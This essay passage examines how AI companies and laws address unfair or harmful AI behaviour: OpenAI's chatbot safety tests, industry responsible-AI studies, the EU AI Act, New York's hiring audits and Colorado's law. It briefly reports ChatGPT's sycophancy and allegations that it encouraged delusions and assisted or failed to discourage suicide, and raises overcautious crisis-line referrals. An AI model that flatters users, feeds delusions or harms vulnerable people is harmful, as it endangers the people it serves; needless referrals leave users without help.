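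The published reductions are also averages, so they don't show whether replies improved as much for teenagers or for people who write in a language other than English. The correction could make ChatGPT recommend a crisis line to people who only wanted to talk about a bad day, a problem that wouldn't appear in a count of unsafe replies.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. When it released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model gave fewer undesirable replies in these areas than GPT-5.1. Such tests can show whether a new model has lost an earlier correction, but they measure the model's replies, not their effects on users.

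To measure harm, a company would need to follow people over time. For example, it could give randomly chosen users an update a few weeks before everyone else, then later ask volunteers from both groups how they were doing. But delaying a change that the company believes is safer would be hard to defend. Surveys would also miss the people who were hurt most if they had stopped using the product or could no longer answer.

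## How companies organise the work and what the law requires

Meta built its advertising correction because a settlement required it, and OpenAI promised tests for sycophancy after users complained in public. Without such pressure, a company's search for unfair treatment depends on who is responsible for it, how much time they get and what the law requires.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but are partly assessing their own work.

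### What changed after 2023

Studies published up to 2022 often found that developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no fairness issues. Those who tested for fairness usually did so on their own initiative or after a public incident, and some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for bias.

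Studies since 2023 describe more organised work. Many companies have in-house procedures for fairness testing, and some teams discuss possible bias when they first define the problem. Companies employ responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Practitioners once unaware of fairness toolkits now use them in their daily work. These toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, are free software for comparing a model's results across groups. Some companies keep internal databases of the faults users report, and some count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

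The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Surveys from different years recruited different people, and those who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI are likely to care about it more than their colleagues do. One study avoided the first problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They also reported a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, although this was their impression rather than a measurement of what their companies did.

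Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two ran controlled experiments. These studies can therefore describe what practitioners do and what gets in their way, but can hardly show whether a dedicated team or a routine test reduces harm. Even comparing companies would need care, because those with many incidents might hire more ethics specialists than those with few.

### Why the work still loses out

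More than 120 of the papers, both early and recent, report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Product teams usually set the budget and the deadline, and the people who test for bias have to work within them. Several of these testers said they had time only for a superficial evaluation.

Managers assign engineers to the product first, which leaves few for fairness testing, and they tend to resist tests that would cost money or delay a release. Staff who take on responsible AI work on top of their normal duties report burnout, and some of their colleagues avoid the work because other projects have more resources. Start-ups have the least capacity for this work because many are struggling to survive.

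Fairness toolkits have spread faster than the knowledge needed to use them. In one of the reviewed studies, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, which fails when other features carry the same information. In another, many practitioners ran every measure a toolkit offered without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. The bank from the first section could make the same kind of argument by reporting only its equal false discovery rates.

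The tools also focus on a model's predictions. Practitioners told researchers that they lacked support for earlier stages, such as exploring and labelling data. Researchers who studied recommender systems found a need for tools that deal with feedback loops. Much of the growth in fairness testing has therefore probably been in checks on a model's output before release.

Companies involve users more than they used to, but mostly late and indirectly. User researchers pass on what people say, usually after the team has settled the main features. By then users can identify faults but can seldom change what the system is for. Teams that want to involve users earlier may have no budget for it, or their leaders may not want outsiders to see an unfinished product. Companies that don't record customers' ethnicity also have trouble finding people from a particular ethnic group.

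Responsibility is also spread across companies. A firm may build a hiring product on another firm's language model and sell it to an employer. To audit the product for bias, the seller needs applicant data that only the employer has, while the employer knows little about how the model works. Barcelona's hiring service had this problem with its ranking platform.

### When people agree on the aim and still disagree

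*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) questions the explanation these obstacles suggest, that companies know what responsible AI requires but lack the time, money or skill to do it. The study draws on interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, including police officers, company staff, researchers and people in organisations that support survivors. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose this field because most people in it are committed to a social purpose, so commercial incentives are a less obvious explanation when practice falls short.

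They argue that a person's profession and workplace influence which problems that person recognises as ethical. Somebody must then judge the concern important, have the means to act on it, and get it built into the software or the rules for its use. The concern can be narrowed or dropped at any of these steps.

This matters most in technical choices. Some systems look for signs of trafficking in online escort advertisements, but the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An engineer may see the choice of features as a question of accuracy, but for a sex worker it determines whether the police turn up. The sex worker's view can go unheard even when everyone on the project cares about ethics. The designers who used medical costs as a proxy for medical need may have made the same kind of mistake.

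If Do-Ngoc and Carmel are right, more staff and longer deadlines would not be enough, because a team can spend the extra time on the problems it already recognises. They recommend permanent arrangements that bring affected people's knowledge into design. But fourteen interviews cannot show how common the pattern is, and studying a field of committed people reveals little about how much commercial pressure matters elsewhere. The two explanations are compatible, because a company could fail to recognise one harm and knowingly postpone work on another.

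### What the EU AI Act asks of systems in use

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties for AI systems in use. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The Act distinguishes a system's deployer, which uses it, from its provider, which develops it or has it developed and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan model and uses it to assess applicants is both provider and deployer.

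The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with its latest amendments. The main duties that concern use are these:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it |
| 15(4) | Provider | If the system keeps learning in use, remove or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs |
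| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system and report risks |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days |

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that mention feedback loops. It would clearly cover policing software that updates its forecasts every day from officers' own records. It is less clear whether it covers a bank that uses a fixed model for two years and then trains a new one on the loans the old one approved, although the selective labels problem is the same. Social media feeds and general chatbots are not in themselves listed as high-risk uses, so the article does not cover most feedback loops based on clicks and ratings.

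The oversight duties cover some of the conditions under which reviewers seem to correct a model's errors, such as having the authority to disagree. But a deployer can meet these duties by appointing suitable people. It doesn't have to show that those people make the decisions fairer, a requirement Ben Green proposed.

Serious incidents under the EU AI Act include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count as one. Reports of unfair treatment under Article 73 will depend on how well the provider monitors results by group under Article 72, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that they were discriminated against.

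### Later start dates and easier bias testing

Almost none of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems a few days before the first were due to start. The European Commission had proposed the regulation in November 2025.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
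| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed parts of the law because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting, are in a chapter whose start date did not change, but the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed. Monitoring and incident reporting will therefore probably begin in practice when the postponed rules take effect. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before providers will need it.

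Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to change the design, even if a redesign would make the tool fairer. Because the rule refers to design, it is unclear whether retraining the tool on new data would end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a city already using a welfare model like Amsterdam's would have until then.

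The amendment also relaxed a duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must only take measures to support that knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers wanted to spare small companies the burden, but lack of training is one of the obstacles that Deng and colleagues found most often.

Another change makes monitoring easier. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, which can prevent a company from comparing groups. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Since July 2026, deployers and the providers of other AI systems may also do so when strictly necessary, and the Act specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must first establish that other data, including artificial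 data, would not be good enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

This permission creates no duty to look for bias. A bank could now lawfully check whether it wrongly flags one ethnic group more often, but it can also choose not to find out. The permission also comes with a ban on giving other parties access to the data, which could make it hard for an outside auditor to check the result.

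### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by race and gender every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid unequal results, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies with it as long as it publishes that result.

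For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits for 18 employers (roughly 5%) and notices to applicants for 13 (roughly 3%), although surveys suggest that the tools it covers are widespread.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its procedure. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't apply, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have done the audit without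 publishing it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell the lawful cases from the unlawful ones.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. That could mean the tools treat groups fairly, but selective publication would produce the same pattern. Suppose 200 employers use covered tools and half the tools fall below the threshold. If 16 employers with good results publish them and only one with bad results does, 94% of the published audits will report ratios above 0.8.

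Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad result. The penalty for staying silent is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a bad result could support a much larger discrimination claim. In a hypothetical example, publishing carries a 10% chance of a case costing $10 million, so its expected cost is $1 million. If the city catches one offender in ten, the expected cost of staying silent for a year is under $55,000. The same incentive exists whenever a law requires disclosure but doesn't protect those who disclose.

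Enforcement has also been weak. The law gives applicants no right to sue, and the researchers knew of no complaints to the city when the study appeared. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit if they don't know that one was due. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account by one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the published material. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing its handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. The Comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agency has agreed to most of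 the recommendations.

The low numbers are therefore weak evidence on whether mandatory audits could work. They do show what happens when employers decide privately whether a law applies to them. The EU Act gives companies some of the same discretion, but a provider that concludes that a listed use is not high-risk must write down its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can request the assessment.

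### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado went further than New York in 2024, when it passed a law that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law would also have required annual impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive AI law in any US state. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June, and the new version drops both requirements, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

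The replacement starts on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) said in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a tool and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the part it played. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review.

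These rights could help an applicant whom the bank refused because of a mistake in a credit record. They help much less with unfairness that appears only when groups are compared, because each refused applicant may receive a plausible explanation. Human review also corrects decisions only for people who ask for it. If people in the worse-treated group ask less often, the gap between groups could grow.

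Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation, if it can be fixed. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law sets out how courts should divide the blame between a tool's developer and its deployer. This division may matter more than the notices, because developers and deployers can now each expect to answer for their own part.

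### Pressure through lawsuits

Courts can also act where no law deals specifically with AI. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built age-appropriate protections, and a court may reject the allegations.

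A suit of this kind concerns what happened to users, so a company cannot answer it just by producing a completed checklist, as it might under an audit rule. That gives companies a reason to prevent harm, including harm to a small group that an average would hide. But a suit comes after people have been hurt, and it works better for a visible injury than for a slightly higher rate of refused loans. It can also discourage monitoring, because an internal study that finds a problem may help the company fix it but may also help a plaintiff prove later that the company knew.

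### Whether legal duties build capacity or paperwork

The evidence that legal duties build capacity comes mainly from what practitioners say about their own companies. In the early studies, privacy was the one concern that many developers already had, and they usually attributed it to data protection law. Practitioners also said that the risk of breaking a law was a good argument for getting staff and money, particularly in companies with an established legal department. Deng and colleagues found that companies wrote policies and created jobs in anticipation of rules not yet in force. This suggests that a law can have an effect before anyone enforces it, and the new staff may also find problems the law doesn't cover.

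There is also evidence that legal requirements produce paperwork. Studies of finance, human resources and health care, where discrimination and privacy laws have applied for years, found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. Deng and colleagues compare this with the history of US employment law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed that companies responded to vague rules against discrimination by setting up procedures, which courts then accepted as evidence of good faith even when the treatment of workers had not changed. Practitioners similarly say that documentation has become a box to tick.

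A law that leads a company to hire a fairness specialist adds capacity, but the specialist may spend the year filling in forms. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they identified. The bank, for example, would record the gap it found in false positive rates, the correction it chose and what happened to the gap afterwards. Such a record is harder to produce without doing the work, although a company could still choose an easy problem to report.

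The argument about anticipation has also weakened. The studies behind it appeared before September 2025, when companies still expected Colorado's law and the first of the EU's rules for high-risk systems to start during 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules, and Colorado has withdrawn the duty that mattered most for fairness. Companies that hired people to prepare may keep them or may decide that the work can wait. Researchers could find out by returning to the same companies, as one of them did with the 26 practitioners, and this time also recording how many staff remain and which systems they have changed.
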